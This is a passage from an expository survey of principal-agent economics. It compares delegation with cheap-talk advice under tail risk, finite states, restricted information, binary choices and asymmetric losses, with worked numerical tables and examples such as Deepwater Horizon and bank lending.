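| Loss under communication | 0.052 | 0.075 |
| Loss under full delegation | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

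The principal hardly changes her response to "a lot", although the worst deviation is now 40% larger. In the most extreme state of the triangular distribution, she falls short of her own ideal by 0.96, while a delegated agent would overshoot it by 0.61. In the uniform case the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.43. The extra precision near zero helps her little because the deviations there were already small.

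In this model, more tail risk always puts a larger share of states inside any given boundary, however many messages an equilibrium has, so the principal makes large adjustments less often. Her loss is not necessarily greater, because the adjustments may also become larger, as they do in the table. Deimen and Szalay can rank the losses in general only with a further restriction on the two densities and only when a is low enough, that is, when interests are sufficiently misaligned. For the family that contains the uniform, triangular and Laplace distributions, they need no such limit on a.

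### Where delegation takes over

That family is the two-sided generalized Pareto distribution, and it allows an exact solution. In the most informative equilibrium, the principal's loss is

σ² × a²(1 − a)/(k − a),

where k is 4 for the uniform distribution, 3 for the triangular and 2 for the Laplace. Heavier tails mean a smaller k and a larger loss. Setting this equal to the loss under delegation, σ²(1 − a)², and cancelling what the two have in common leaves a² = (1 − a)(k − a), which gives

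a = k/(k + 1).

Delegation is better than communication when a is above 0.80 for the uniform distribution, 0.75 for the triangular and 0.67 for the Laplace.

When a = 0.77 and the variance is 1, the principal's loss from delegation is 0.23², or 0.0529, whatever the shape of the distribution. The loss from communication is 0.5929 × 0.23/3.23 = 0.0422 with a uniform state and 0.5929 × 0.23/2.23 = 0.0612 with a triangular one. The principal should therefore ask for advice if the distribution is uniform and delegate if it is triangular, even though the agent, the disagreement in every state and the variance are the same. With a Laplace state, the loss from communication is 0.1109, more than twice the loss from delegation.

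The small-bias result holds for all three shapes, because the loss under delegation again shrinks faster than the loss under communication as a approaches 1. The shape determines how much disagreement the principal can accept before she should stop delegating. An agent who wants x when the principal wants ax overreacts by a factor of 1/a. The principal should delegate if the overreaction is below 25% with a uniform state, and she can accept up to 50% with a Laplace state.

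The two-cluster example fits the same pattern. With the clusters centered on zero, the plan needs to change by between 0.4 and 0.5 in one direction or the other. This distribution has almost no tails, since every deviation is nearly the same size. The density isn't log-concave, so the general theorems don't cover it, but a direct calculation shows that communication does better than delegation until a reaches about 0.94. The table orders the shapes by kurtosis, a standard measure of how much of the variance comes from rare, large deviations.

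| Distribution | Kurtosis | Delegation wins from a = | Overreaction at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of width 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Uniform | 1.8 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Triangular | 2.4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Normal | 3 | 0.702 or higher | 42% or less |
| Laplace | 6 | 0.67 | 50% |

Among the generalized Pareto distributions from uniform to Laplace, the principal needs to know how heavy the tails are only when a is between 0.67 and 0.80. Communication is always better for the principal below that range, and delegation is always better above it.

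### Normal against Laplace

The uniform and triangular distributions have hard limits, so "tail risk" may not be the right name for the difference between them. The normal and Laplace distributions both extend without limit, but the normal density falls off much faster in the extremes.

Deimen and Szalay have no exact formula for the loss from communication with a normal state, but they derive an upper bound. By that bound, communication beats delegation at least up to a = 0.702, compared with 0.667 for the Laplace distribution. At a = 0.68 and a variance of 1, the loss from delegation is 0.102. The loss from communication is 0.112 with a Laplace state and at most 0.087 with a normal one, so the shape of the tails alone changes which is better. The true threshold for the normal distribution may be higher than 0.702, which would widen the range of a where the better choice differs between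 the two distributions.

They also compare distributions with thinner and heavier tails than the Laplace's. Communication again does worse with the heavier tails, provided that a is low enough. But in this model the agent already knows the state. In their earlier model, from 2019, the agent first chooses what to learn about several aspects of the problem, and communication beats delegation in an environment with heavy tails. So a principal who expects extreme events has a reason to delegate to an expert who already has the facts, but not necessarily to one who must still decide which facts to collect.

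### The Deepwater Horizon illustration

Deimen and Szalay illustrate the model with the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Between 1990 and 2009, the share of the Gulf's oil that came from deepwater wells rose from 4% to 80%. They read this as an increase in tail risk, because conditions in deep water are more often extreme. BP is the principal and its subcontractors are the agent. BP had a budget and a schedule that were costly to depart from, and it kept to its procedures when experts suggested significant changes. For instance, it used 6 centralizers, which hold the well's steel casing in the middle of the hole, instead of 16. In the model, a principal in BP's position should respond to an increase in tail risk by letting the expert decide.

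The paper does not claim that its model adequately describes the BP case. The example still makes the assumptions concrete: it is easy to see why the cost of changing a drilling plan would rise with the size of the change, and why BP would discount advice from people who did not pay for the delay. But it isn't evidence for the theorem, because nobody has estimated the distribution of drilling conditions or the value of a. If a was below 0.67, BP should have kept the decision for itself even with Laplace tails. A single disaster is also little evidence of how often advice had worked well before.

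In the model, a principal underreacts to an extreme state because the message she receives also covers milder ones, but BP had specific recommendations about equipment and procedures. The theory would fit if BP discounted them as exaggerated, but not if it understood them and misjudged the risk. The model also counts only the principal's own losses. If most of the damage from a spill falls on other people, what is best for the company is a poor guide to who should decide.

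### Less conflict and worse advice

*The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about shape from a different starting point. In its examples the state is never negative. The principal wants the action x and the agent wants a fixed percentage more, so they agree when x is zero. The paper compares a uniform density, one that falls in a straight line to zero and one that falls exponentially, which are the positive halves of the uniform, triangular and Laplace distributions.

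Suppose the agent wants 1.3x, which corresponds to a = 0.77. The table gives the average disagreement and the losses when all three densities have the same variance, σ². The losses under communication come from Alonso and Rantakari's formula, and the losses under delegation are 0.09 times the average of x².

| Density | Average disagreement | Loss under communication | Loss under full delegation |
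|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.52σ | 0.286σ² | 0.36σ² |
| Falling in a straight line | 0.42σ | 0.310σ² | 0.27σ² |
| Falling exponentially | 0.30σ | 0.375σ² | 0.18σ² |

The parties disagree least, on average, in the exponential case, but the principal also learns least in that case. Alonso and Rantakari explain this through her response to a vague message, the same lean that enters Dilmé's equation. When high states are rare, she responds more cautiously, so the intervals must widen faster. Having fewer high states also has an advantage, because messages are coarsest for those states, but at equal variance the effect of her cautious response is larger.

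This is compatible with Deimen and Szalay's account, in which extreme disagreement makes communication fail, even though the two look like opposites. Average disagreement can fall while extreme disagreement grows, because at a given variance, heavier tails mean many small deviations and a few very large ones. In the symmetric model with a variance of 1, the average size of a deviation falls from 0.87 for the uniform distribution to 0.82 for the triangular and 0.71 for the Laplace, so there too average disagreement falls as advice gets worse. In both models, closer agreement in every state improves advice when the distribution is held fixed.

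The last two columns also reproduce the reversal at a = 0.77. Communication wins with the uniform density, and delegation wins with the other two. More rounds of talk would not change this, because Alonso and Rantakari prove that in games of this kind a single message from the agent already gives the principal the best result that any form of communication could, even one with a trustworthy mediator. The principal's expected payoff in these games increases with the agent's payoff in the state where the two agree. In the equilibrium with infinitely many messages, the agent gets exactly its ideal action in that state, so no other form of communication can give the principal more.

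With a constant bias, there is no state in which the principal and the expert prefer the same action, and there is no equally simple formula. Alonso and Rantakari still expect shape to have the same effect, because the effect comes from how the principal responds and not from the form of the bias. Dilmé's approximation for small biases is consistent with this. At equal variance, the loss under communication is about 1.15bσ for the uniform density and 1.41bσ for the linearly decreasing density, while the loss under delegation is b² for both.

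## Finite states, few actions and limited information

The small-bias result relies on an agent that can always tell a small lie. An agent that can distinguish only a few well-separated cases cannot do this, and it tells the truth if even its smallest lie would move the principal's action too far to benefit the agent. The principal then loses nothing by keeping the decision, while under full delegation she still loses b². The two-cluster example came close to this, and the small-bias result reverses completely when the states are fully separate.

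### Three states

Suppose the right share of the investor's savings to put into the fund is 0%, 50% or 100%, each equally likely, and b = 0.1. When the right share is 0%, the firm would like 10%. It reports honestly because an honest report leads to 0%, which is 10 points too low for the firm, while the smallest exaggeration leads to 50%, which is 40 points too high. The same reasoning applies when the right share is 50%, and when it is 100% the firm has nothing higher to claim. The investor therefore takes her ideal action in every state, so her loss is zero, compared with 0.01 under full delegation.

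In general, let g be the gap between one state and the next. An honest report leaves the action b below the agent's ideal, and the smallest exaggeration puts it g − b above. The agent is honest as long as b is no larger than g − b, that is, as long as

b ≤ g/2.

The bias must be at most half the gap, which here means at most 1/4. For every bias between 0 and 1/4, communication is better than full delegation. A smaller bias doesn't reverse this ranking, because the loss under communication is already zero.

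For larger biases, the agent can still separate state 0 from the other two states if b is at most 3/8, but it can convey no information if b is higher.

| Bias b | What the agent reports | Loss under communication | Loss under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | The exact state | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | The exact state | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | Only whether the state is 0 | 0.0417 | 0.0900 |
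| 0.39 | Nothing | 0.1667 | 0.1521 |
| 0.42 | Nothing | 0.1667 | 0.1764 |

Full delegation is the better choice only when b is between 0.375, where advice becomes useless, and 0.408, the standard deviation of the state.

Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, argue that such situations are realistic. They give the example of a jury, whose evidence may clearly exonerate the defendant, clearly show guilt of murder, or show that there was a murder but leave the defendant's guilt in doubt. In their model, the principal lists the permitted decisions and the agent chooses one. There are T equally likely states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so neighbouring states are 1/(T − 1) apart. If the bias is at most half that distance, the principal lists the T decisions that are ideal for her, and the agent always picks the one that matches the state. Communication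 does equally well under the same condition, and the principal doesn't have to commit to a list, because she wants to take these decisions anyway once she has heard the truth.

### From a few states to a continuum

Anesi and Seidmann argue that it matters whether a model has a continuum of states or a long list of separate ones, because the agent's temptation to lie constrains the principal much less when the states are separate. On their view, the limited precision of measurement does not make a continuum just a convenient approximation to a long list.

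To see when the continuum becomes a good approximation, we can hold b at 0.05 and increase the number of equally likely, evenly spaced states between 0 and 1. The agent can report every state honestly only if neighboring states are at least 0.1 apart, which allows at most 11 states. The table gives the lowest loss under communication when the agent does not randomize between messages.

| Number of states | Gap | Loss under communication | Loss under full delegation |
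|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 12 | 0.091 | 0.0107 | 0.0025 |
| 21 | 0.050 | 0.0099 | 0.0025 |
| 101 | 0.010 | 0.0151 | 0.0025 |
| Continuum | none | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |

The twelfth state makes an abrupt difference. With a gap of 0.091, an agent whose reports the principal believed would claim the next state up every time, so full honesty breaks down everywhere at once. In the best remaining equilibrium, the agent reports only which of four groups the state belongs to, and the groups contain 1, 2, 4 and 5 states. The loss under communication goes from zero to more than four times the loss under delegation. (It is slightly lower with 21 states than with 12 because groups have to contain whole numbers of states.)

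Anesi and Seidmann prove that, in their model, the best list of permitted decisions approaches the one that is optimal in a continuum as the number of states grows. But this result holds the bias fixed. If the number of states is fixed instead and the bias shrinks, the bias eventually falls below half the gap between neighbouring states and communication is perfect. With b = 0.001, for example, an agent can report honestly on 501 different states. The small-bias result therefore depends on whether the agent can tell apart cases that differ by less than twice its bias, and a large number of states does not guarantee that it can.

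### An agent who sees less

Even when the possible states form a continuum, the reversal occurs if the expert cannot distinguish states that lie close together. The principal may be able to arrange this. Maxim Ivanov's *Informational control and organizational design* studies arrangements in which the principal restricts the precision of the expert's information without learning its content.

Suppose that in the uniform-quadratic case the range is divided into cells of width 2b, and the agent learns only which cell the state is in. With b = 0.05 there are ten cells. A firm that learns the right share is between 40% and 50% expects it to be 45% and would like the investor to choose 50%. She chooses the midpoint, 45%, if the firm reports the cell truthfully, and 55% if it claims the next cell up. Both are 5 percentage points from what the firm wants, so it has no reason to lie.

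The investor's loss is then the variance within a cell, (2b)²/12 = b²/3. This is a third of the b² she loses by delegating to a fully informed agent. At b = 0.05, the comparison is as follows.

| Who decides | What the agent knows | Principal's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, after advice | The exact state | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Agent | The exact state | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Principal, after advice | One of ten cells | 0.0008 | 0.0033 |
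| Agent | One of ten cells | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |

The principal's typical error is 2.9 percentage points when a less informed firm advises her, compared with 5 when a fully informed firm decides. Coarse information helps her only if she keeps the decision, because a firm that decides on coarse information adds its bias to the imprecision. If she keeps the decision, the firm also benefits from knowing less, and its loss falls from 0.0184 to 0.0033 because she now believes what it tells her.

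When the cells don't fit exactly, the principal can use the largest number of equal cells that are at least 2b wide. Communication then beats full delegation for every bias up to 1/4. Above 1/4 no division into cells works, because the midpoints of any two cells that fill the range are 1/2 apart, which is less than 2b. Delegation to a fully informed agent is therefore the best of these arrangements only for biases between 0.25 and 0.289.

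A less informed agent still wants an action b higher than the principal does, but it no longer has a lie that would move her action by the right amount. Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, loosely describes this as the agent's preferences being more closely aligned with the principal's.

The same paper shows that the principal can do better still by letting the agent learn in stages. Suppose again that b = 0.05. The principal orders a test of whether the state is at least 0.99, then 0.98, and so on downwards, and the agent reports each result. If the first positive result comes at 0.60, the agent knows that the state is between 0.60 and 0.61 and would like an action of about 0.655. But its earlier negative reports have ruled out every action above 0.605, so it can do no better than tell the truth. While the results are negative, the agent knows only that the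 state is below the last cutoff, which is too vague to make it attractive to falsely report a positive result.

This works until the cutoff reaches 4b, or 0.20. An agent who knows only that the state is below 0.20 expects the state to be 0.10 and wants an action of 0.15, which is as close to 0.20 as to 0.10. At any lower cutoff, it would prefer to claim a positive result. If the principal learns nothing more about states below 0.20, her loss is about 0.0007, slightly less than with the ten cells. At b = 0.01, her loss is about a sixth of the loss with cells of width 2b. Ivanov proves that the relative advantage of testing in stages grows without limit as the bias shrinks.

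### What it takes to limit information

Ivanov illustrates the staged tests with defense procurement. The military knows how to evaluate a weapon, Congress sets the budget, and the military tends to favor weapons that cost too much. If a weapon's value depends on the highest temperature at which it works, Congress could require field tests at specified temperatures, starting with the highest, and a report after each one. Each test shows the military only whether the weapon works at that temperature.

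In this example, the principal needs to control which tests take place and be sure that the agent has no other source of information. Suppose the firm is supposed to know only that the right share is "between 40% and 50%", but secretly finds out that it is 48%. The firm would now like 53%, which is closer to the 55% it can get by exaggerating than to the 45% it gets by being honest. With cells of width 2b, the firm gains by exaggerating whenever it knows that the true share is in the upper half of its cell. Wider cells leave more room for honesty, but a fully informed firm would still exaggerate in the top 5 points of each cell. The principal also needs to know the bias to choose the width.

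Restricting an agent's information is therefore realistic when the principal owns the data or runs the tests, but much less so when she consults the agent because of what it already knows.

An agent's ignorance can be useful to the principal even if she can restrict its decisions as well as its information. Anesi and Seidmann compare an expert, which sees the exact state, with an "amateur", which cannot tell some of the states apart. Let the states be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and let b = 0.4. With the expert, the principal does best by permitting the decisions 0.2, 0.6 and 0.867, and her loss is 0.042. She can reduce her loss to 0.033 by using an amateur that confuses 0 with 1/3 and permitting only 0.267 and 0.867. In either of those two states, the amateur expects 1/6 and wants 0.567, so it is indifferent between the permitted decisions and can take the lower one. An expert with the same list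 would choose 0.867 if it saw 1/3.

An amateur's advantage over the expert depends on the bias. When the bias is at most half the gap, the expert makes perfect decisions from the right list, so an amateur can only be worse. When the bias is so large that delegation has no value even with the best list, an amateur doesn't help either. With at least four states, some amateur beats the expert for a range of biases in between. Anesi and Seidmann show that the same is true in the continuous uniform-quadratic case whenever delegation has any value.

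### Accept or reject

Many decisions allow only two actions. A bank approves or rejects a loan, and an editor accepts or rejects a paper. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) compares delegation and communication for such choices. In the model, a project is either good or bad, and the agent observes a noisy signal of its quality. Rejecting the project gives both parties zero. Accepting a bad project gives both the same loss, while accepting a good one benefits both but benefits the agent more.

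Suppose a good loan earns the bank 1 and a bad one loses it 2. The loan officer's signal is an estimate, s, of the probability that the loan is good, and every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The bank's expected gain from approving is s − 2(1 − s), so it wants to approve when s is at least 2/3. An officer with a bonus of 1 expects 2s − 2(1 − s) and wants to approve when s is at least 1/2.

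If the bank delegates, the officer approves every loan with s of 1/2 or more. If the bank asks for advice, the officer recommends the same loans. The bank knows that some of them are not good enough, but it can't tell which. On average, a recommended loan has s = 0.75 and earns 0.25, so the bank approves them all. The bank earns 0.125 per application under either arrangement, compared with 0.167 if it could see the officer's estimate.

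More detailed advice wouldn't help, because the bank has only two actions and so has use for only two messages. If the officer could call a loan "excellent" or "acceptable", and the bank approved only the excellent ones, the officer would describe every loan they wanted approved as excellent.

Garfagnini and colleagues prove that communication is equivalent to delegation whenever it is informative, and better when it isn't. In the example, it stops being informative when the bonus exceeds 3. With a bonus of 4, the officer would recommend any loan with s above 0.286. Those loans lose money on average, so the bank ignores the officer and rejects everything. It earns zero, whereas it would lose 0.051 per application by delegating. If bad loans lost so little that the bank would approve every application without advice, it would follow the officer's recommendations whatever the bonus, because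 an officer who leans towards approval has no reason to recommend too many rejections.

Having few actions has a different effect from having few states. With three states and a free choice of action, the principal learns the truth and takes her own ideal action. With two actions, the agent's bias affects the decision under both delegation and communication, because the principal cannot correct for a slanted recommendation by approving a slightly smaller loan. She can make that kind of correction in the uniform-quadratic case.

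Delegation and communication are no longer equally good when the principal has some information of her own, such as the findings of the bank's underwriting department. She might then decide the clear cases herself and delegate only the doubtful ones. Garfagnini and colleagues show that advice with two messages gives exactly the same result, because in both cases the officer's opinion matters only when the bank's own evidence is inconclusive, and the officer takes this into account. A third message helps because a lukewarm recommendation can persuade a bank whose own evidence is fairly good but not one whose evidence is weaker. The bank can therefore combine the two sources of information more precisely than by delegating. With three messages, communication is strictly better than delegating the doubtful cases. It is also better than requiring both parties to vote in favor, because an officer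 who knows that the bank must also agree has less reason to be careful.

### Right or wrong answers

With more than two actions, communication can still match delegation if each action is either right or wrong and all errors are equally bad. *Optimally Biased Expertise* analyzes such a case. A president and a minister both want the policy that fits the circumstances, but they start with different beliefs about them. The minister can investigate, but bears all the effort of doing so. The president prefers a minister who is less certain than she is, because such a minister investigates more.

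With two policies, L and R, a president who is initially 70% sure that R is right does best to appoint a minister who is 60% sure. Suppose the minister investigates until 80% sure that one policy is right, then recommends it. If the recommendation is L, the president, who started out more skeptical of L, is only 72% sure that it is right, but she follows the recommendation because 72% is more than half. If the recommendation is R, she is 86% sure and follows it too. They disagree about the probabilities but agree on what to do, so it makes no difference who formally decides.

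The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists for any number of states and actions, provided that the president can choose her minister from people with every possible set of beliefs. The result depends on each policy being either right or wrong, with nothing in between. If the policy were a number and the loss grew with the distance from the right one, the president would adjust every recommendation a little towards her own view. The minister would foresee this, and the usual distortion would return.

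### Agents who know only part of what matters

Several factors may determine the best action, and an agent may be an expert on only some of them. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, study this case in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. They find that the agent's partial ignorance can make its advice worse or better, and can even lead to full honesty, depending on a statistic they call the effective bias. They also find that no general statement is possible about whether the principal should delegate, however close the two parties' preferences are and even if losses are quadratic.

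In the simplest case, the firm's limited information does not change the difference in loss between communication and delegation. Suppose the right share is the sum of a part that the firm observes, uniform on [0,1], and an independent part with variance 0.01 that nobody observes. The unobserved part adds 0.01 to the investor's loss whoever decides, so with b = 0.05 the loss is 0.0259 under communication and 0.0125 under delegation. This agrees with another result of Agastya and colleagues, that under quadratic losses the riskiness of the unknown factors does not affect the quality of the advice.

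The comparison changes when the disagreement depends on something the agent doesn't know. Suppose the firm will want 5 points more than the investor does if the fund's commission goes up next year and 5 points less if it goes down. If both are equally likely and the firm doesn't know which will happen, then with quadratic losses it wants, on average, what she wants. It therefore reports the share truthfully, and communication and delegation lead to the same decision. If the probability of an increase is 80%, the average disagreement is 3 points, and she faces the usual problem with a bias of 0.03. In both cases the two parties' ideal actions end up 5 points apart, so she can't judge from that distance alone how much she would gain by delegating.

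A small bias therefore favors delegation only if it describes the disagreement that remains given what the agent knows.

### Agents who choose what to learn

An agent that doesn't have the information yet must decide what to find out, and the decision may depend on whether it will advise or act. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) shows that an agent that has to pay for information passes all of it on in every equilibrium, because it gains nothing by paying to distinguish two cases and then reporting them in the same way. In the uniform-quadratic case with an upward bias, an agent that can choose any finite division of the range can give more precise advice when it recommends a high action, whereas the advice of an agent that already knows the state always becomes less precise as the recommended action rises.

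While that setting concerns the amount of information, the 2019 article by Deimen and Szalay, mentioned in the discussion of heavy tails, concerns the kind. The working-paper version, *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2018), assumes that the principal's ideal action and the agent's are two different unknown quantities. Both have mean zero and variance σ², and their correlation, ρ, is positive. At first neither party knows anything more, so they agree that an action of zero is best. The agent can then learn about either quantity as precisely as it likes, at no cost. The principal sees what the agent chooses to investigate but not what it finds.

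If the principal delegates, the agent learns its own ideal action exactly and takes it. The principal's expected loss is then the average squared difference between their ideal actions, 2(1 − ρ)σ².

If the principal has kept the decision and the agent learns only its own ideal action, she discounts its advice and much of the information is lost, as in the previous section. The agent can avoid this by learning her ideal action exactly and its own only imprecisely. With the right amount of imprecision, the agent's best estimate of its own ideal action is also the principal's best estimate of hers once she hears it. The agent then has no reason to lie, and she follows its advice exactly. If the agent learned nothing about its own ideal action, its best estimate would be ρ times hers, and it would want to understate its findings. With the right imprecision, the principal loses nothing through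 vagueness or discounting, but some error remains because the agent reports this estimate instead of her exact ideal action. Her loss is (1 − ρ)σ², half of what it is under delegation, whatever the correlation.

The table shows the principal's loss when the variance is 1 and both quantities have Laplace distributions. The first column of losses is for an agent that already knows its own ideal action and cannot choose.

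| Correlation ρ | Communication, fixed information | Full delegation | Communication, agent chooses what to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.467 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

When the agent's information is fixed, delegation is better if the correlation is above 2/3, the threshold already given for the Laplace distribution. When the agent chooses what to learn, communication is better at every correlation below 1.

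The result relies on several conditions, of which the agent's motive is the most delicate. With a Laplace distribution, the agent is indifferent between learning its own ideal action and learning the principal's, because learning its own would give it more useful information but lose the same amount in transmission. Deimen and Szalay assume that it then does what is better for the principal. With heavier tails the assumption is unnecessary, because an agent that studied only its own interests would lose so much in transmission that it strictly prefers to study the principal's. With a uniform distribution, less is lost in transmission. The agent can convey 75% of what it knows just by saying whether the action should be above or below zero, compared with 50% in the Laplace case. It therefore studies its own interests and accepts the loss, and the ordinary comparison between delegation and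 communication applies again.

The principal must also be able to see what the agent investigates. Deimen and Szalay have in mind an in-house consultant who has to request files from the firm, so the firm knows which ones the consultant has read. If the agent could investigate in secret, it would have no incentive to study the principal's interests, and communication would work badly.

Finally, before the agent starts work, she has to settle who will decide. Suppose she instead waits to see what it has learned. With a correlation of 0.8, the agent studies only its own ideal action, knowing that she will then find it best to delegate, and her loss is 0.4 instead of 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the agent gives her interests just enough attention to make her willing to delegate. Her loss is then 0.75, compared with 1.0 if she delegates from the start and 0.5 if she commits to keeping the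 decision.

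## Losses that are not quadratic

Nearly all the examples so far use squared losses, mostly for convenience. *Random Cap* (2026), a paper on how to limit an agent's choices, describes quadratic loss as primarily a tractability assumption. Under quadratic loss, the expected loss from a random action depends only on the action's mean and variance, while under other losses the whole distribution may matter. Below, the state is still uniform on [0,1] and the bias is still constant, so only the loss changes. Results without a named source are direct calculations.

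### Powers other than two

Suppose an error of size e causes the investor a loss of |e|^p, where p is any positive number. With p = 1, every percentage point of error adds the same loss. With p = 4, small errors cause almost no loss and large ones cause very large losses. With p below 1, the first point of error adds the most loss.

The intervals are the same as with squared losses, both for convex losses, where p is at least 1, and for p below 1, because the principal still chooses midpoints. If she chooses a point at distance a from the bottom of an interval of width w, her total loss over the interval is proportional to a^(p+1) + (w − a)^(p+1), which is smallest at a = w/2.

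Inside an interval of width w, the average loss is (w/2)^p/(p + 1). For small biases the width at state x is about √(8bx), as before, so half the width is √(2bx). Averaging over all states gives a loss under communication of about

(2b)^(p/2) / ((p + 1)(p/2 + 1)).

The loss under full delegation is b^p. Under communication the exponent of b is p/2, so for every positive p, delegation has the lower loss when b is small enough. With p = 2, the formula for the communication loss gives b/3, which matches the quadratic case.

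The table compares delegation and communication at b = 0.01. Its fifth column gives the constant error that would cause the principal the same loss as communication. Under delegation, the equivalent error is always 1 point.

| p | Full delegation | Communication, by the formula | Communication, exact | Equivalent constant error | Threshold bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 4.0 points | 0.139 |
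| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0471 | 0.0469 | 4.7 points | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00333 | 0.00330 | 5.7 points | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000267 | 0.0000260 | 7.1 points | 0.334 |

Dessein's result for convex, symmetric losses covers the last three rows. It doesn't cover p = 1/2, where each further point of error adds less to the loss than the one before. The small-bias result still holds there, but the stronger claim that delegation beats all informative communication fails. At b = 0.2, for example, the firm can still tell the investor whether the right share is above or below 10%. With p = 1/2 her loss is then 0.417, compared with 0.447 under delegation. Communication does better because it sometimes gets the share almost exactly right, and under this loss those near hits outweigh the larger errors it makes at other times.

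### The principal's risk aversion

Dessein notes in the 2000 version of his paper that the benefits of delegation vary with the principal's risk aversion. A principal with a higher p is more risk-averse, meaning she would accept a larger average error to avoid the occasional very large one. In the uniform case with symmetric losses, the threshold rises with p, so greater risk aversion favors delegation.

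Suppose delegation is better than communication for a principal with some loss function L. A more risk-averse principal has the loss φ(L), where φ is increasing and convex. The intervals are the same for both principals, and so are the errors. Delegation always produces the error b, so her loss from it is φ(L(b)). Communication produces errors of various sizes, so by convexity her average loss from it is at least φ of the first principal's average loss. That average is larger than L(b), so she also prefers delegation. Greater risk aversion therefore never makes a principal in this setting switch from delegation to communication, but it can make her switch from communication to delegation.

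In the extreme case, a principal might care only about the worst possible error. With b = 0.01, this is 1 point under delegation and 13 points, half the width of the top interval, under communication.

The argument holds only if the delegated agent's error is the same in every state. When the disagreement grows with the state, as in the model of Deimen and Szalay, delegation also leads to large errors in some states, especially if the state is heavy-tailed. A risk-averse principal then has to weigh those errors against the large errors under communication.

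The result holds even at p = 1/2, so the appeal of delegation at small biases does not depend on risk aversion. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, similarly find that surprisingly few results in the wider literature depend on risk aversion, while surprisingly many depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy is chosen. The examples here share that assumption, because a given state shifts the right action by a known amount and adds no risk that depends on the action.

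### When overshooting costs more

Dessein's result is for symmetric losses, but many real losses are asymmetric. An investor who puts too little into the fund misses some growth, while one who puts in too much may have to sell at a bad time.

Suppose her loss is 4e² from investing e too much and e² from investing e too little. The firm's loss is still the squared distance from x + b. The ideal actions haven't changed, so the bias is still b.

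The investor now reads every message cautiously. If the state lies in an interval of width w and she chooses a point at distance a above the bottom, her loss is smallest when

4a² = (w − a)², which gives a = w/3.

She chooses a point a third of the way up instead of halfway. At a boundary between a lower interval of width w and an upper one of width v, the lower action is now 2w/3 below the boundary and the upper action is v/3 above it. The firm is indifferent when

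2w/3 + b = v/3 − b, which gives v = 2w + 6b.

Each interval is at least twice as wide as the one below, however small the bias is, so the top interval always covers more than half of the range. With b = 0.01 there are four messages, and the highest stands for every share above 40%. The investor puts in 60% on hearing it.

As b goes to zero, the widths approach 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The expected loss inside an interval is 4w²/27. Weighting by the widths and adding up gives

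(4/27) × (1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …) = 4/189,

or about 0.021. The loss under communication never falls below this for any positive bias. When b is exactly zero, the two parties want the same action in every state, and an equilibrium exists in which the firm reports everything and the investor loses nothing. The slightest bias destroys that equilibrium, and no other equilibrium comes close to it.

Under delegation she loses 4b², because the firm always errs in the direction that she minds more. That is four times her loss in the symmetric case, but it still goes to zero as b does.

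If the firm shares the asymmetry, so that going e above its own ideal costs it 4e² and falling e short costs it e², communication recovers. The firm is now indifferent at the boundary when

2w/3 + b = 2(v/3 − b), which gives v = w + 4.5b.

The intervals again grow by a fixed amount, and the loss returns to its usual order, which is b under communication (about 2b/3) and b² under delegation.

| Bias b | Full delegation | Communication, only the principal minds overshooting more | Communication, both mind it more |
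|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0686 | 0.0315 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0353 | 0.0066 |
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 0.0236 | 0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000004 | 0.0215 | 0.00007 |

A milder asymmetry has the same effect, but smaller. If her loss from overshooting is r times her loss from undershooting by the same amount, each interval is at least √r times as wide as the one below it. With r = 1.21, the loss under communication cannot fall below about 0.0003.

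The direction of the asymmetry also matters. Suppose the investor minds missing growth more, so that undershooting by e gives a loss of 4e² and overshooting by e gives a loss of e². She now chooses a point two thirds of the way up each interval, and the boundary condition becomes v = w/2 + 3b. Going up the range, the widths settle at 6b. At that width her action is exactly b above the midpoint, so her own lean offsets the firm's bias and the firm has no reason to exaggerate further. The loss under communication is then about (4/27) × (6b)², or 5.3b². The loss under delegation is b², still about five times smaller, but the ratio no longer grows as the bias shrinks. At b = 0.01 the exact losses are 0.0005 under communication and 0.0001 under delegation.

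The threshold bias is 0.192 when the principal minds overshooting more and 0.385 when she minds undershooting more. In both cases, deciding without advice becomes as good as delegating at the threshold.

### What matters about the agent's loss

Under full delegation, the agent takes its ideal action, so how much it would lose from any other action doesn't matter to the principal. Under communication, the shape of the agent's loss affects what it can credibly say. An agent at the boundary between two messages has to choose between an action below its ideal and one above it. If it minds overshooting more, it will be less willing to exaggerate, and the message above the boundary can be more precise.

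Only asymmetry in the loss has this effect, as Dilmé also notes, because the boundary condition is the same for every symmetric loss.

Dilmé's general equation also shows that a gentler kind of asymmetry does less damage. Suppose the principal's loss is e² + ke³ and the agent's is e² + me³, where e is positive for an overshoot and all errors are fairly small. With k = 1, overshooting by 10 points costs about 22% more than undershooting by 10, but for an error of 1 point the difference is only 2%. The asymmetry fades as errors shrink, while in the previous example it stayed at four to one at every scale. For a uniform state, the coarseness of communication then satisfies

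c′(x) = 8 + (k − m) × c(x).

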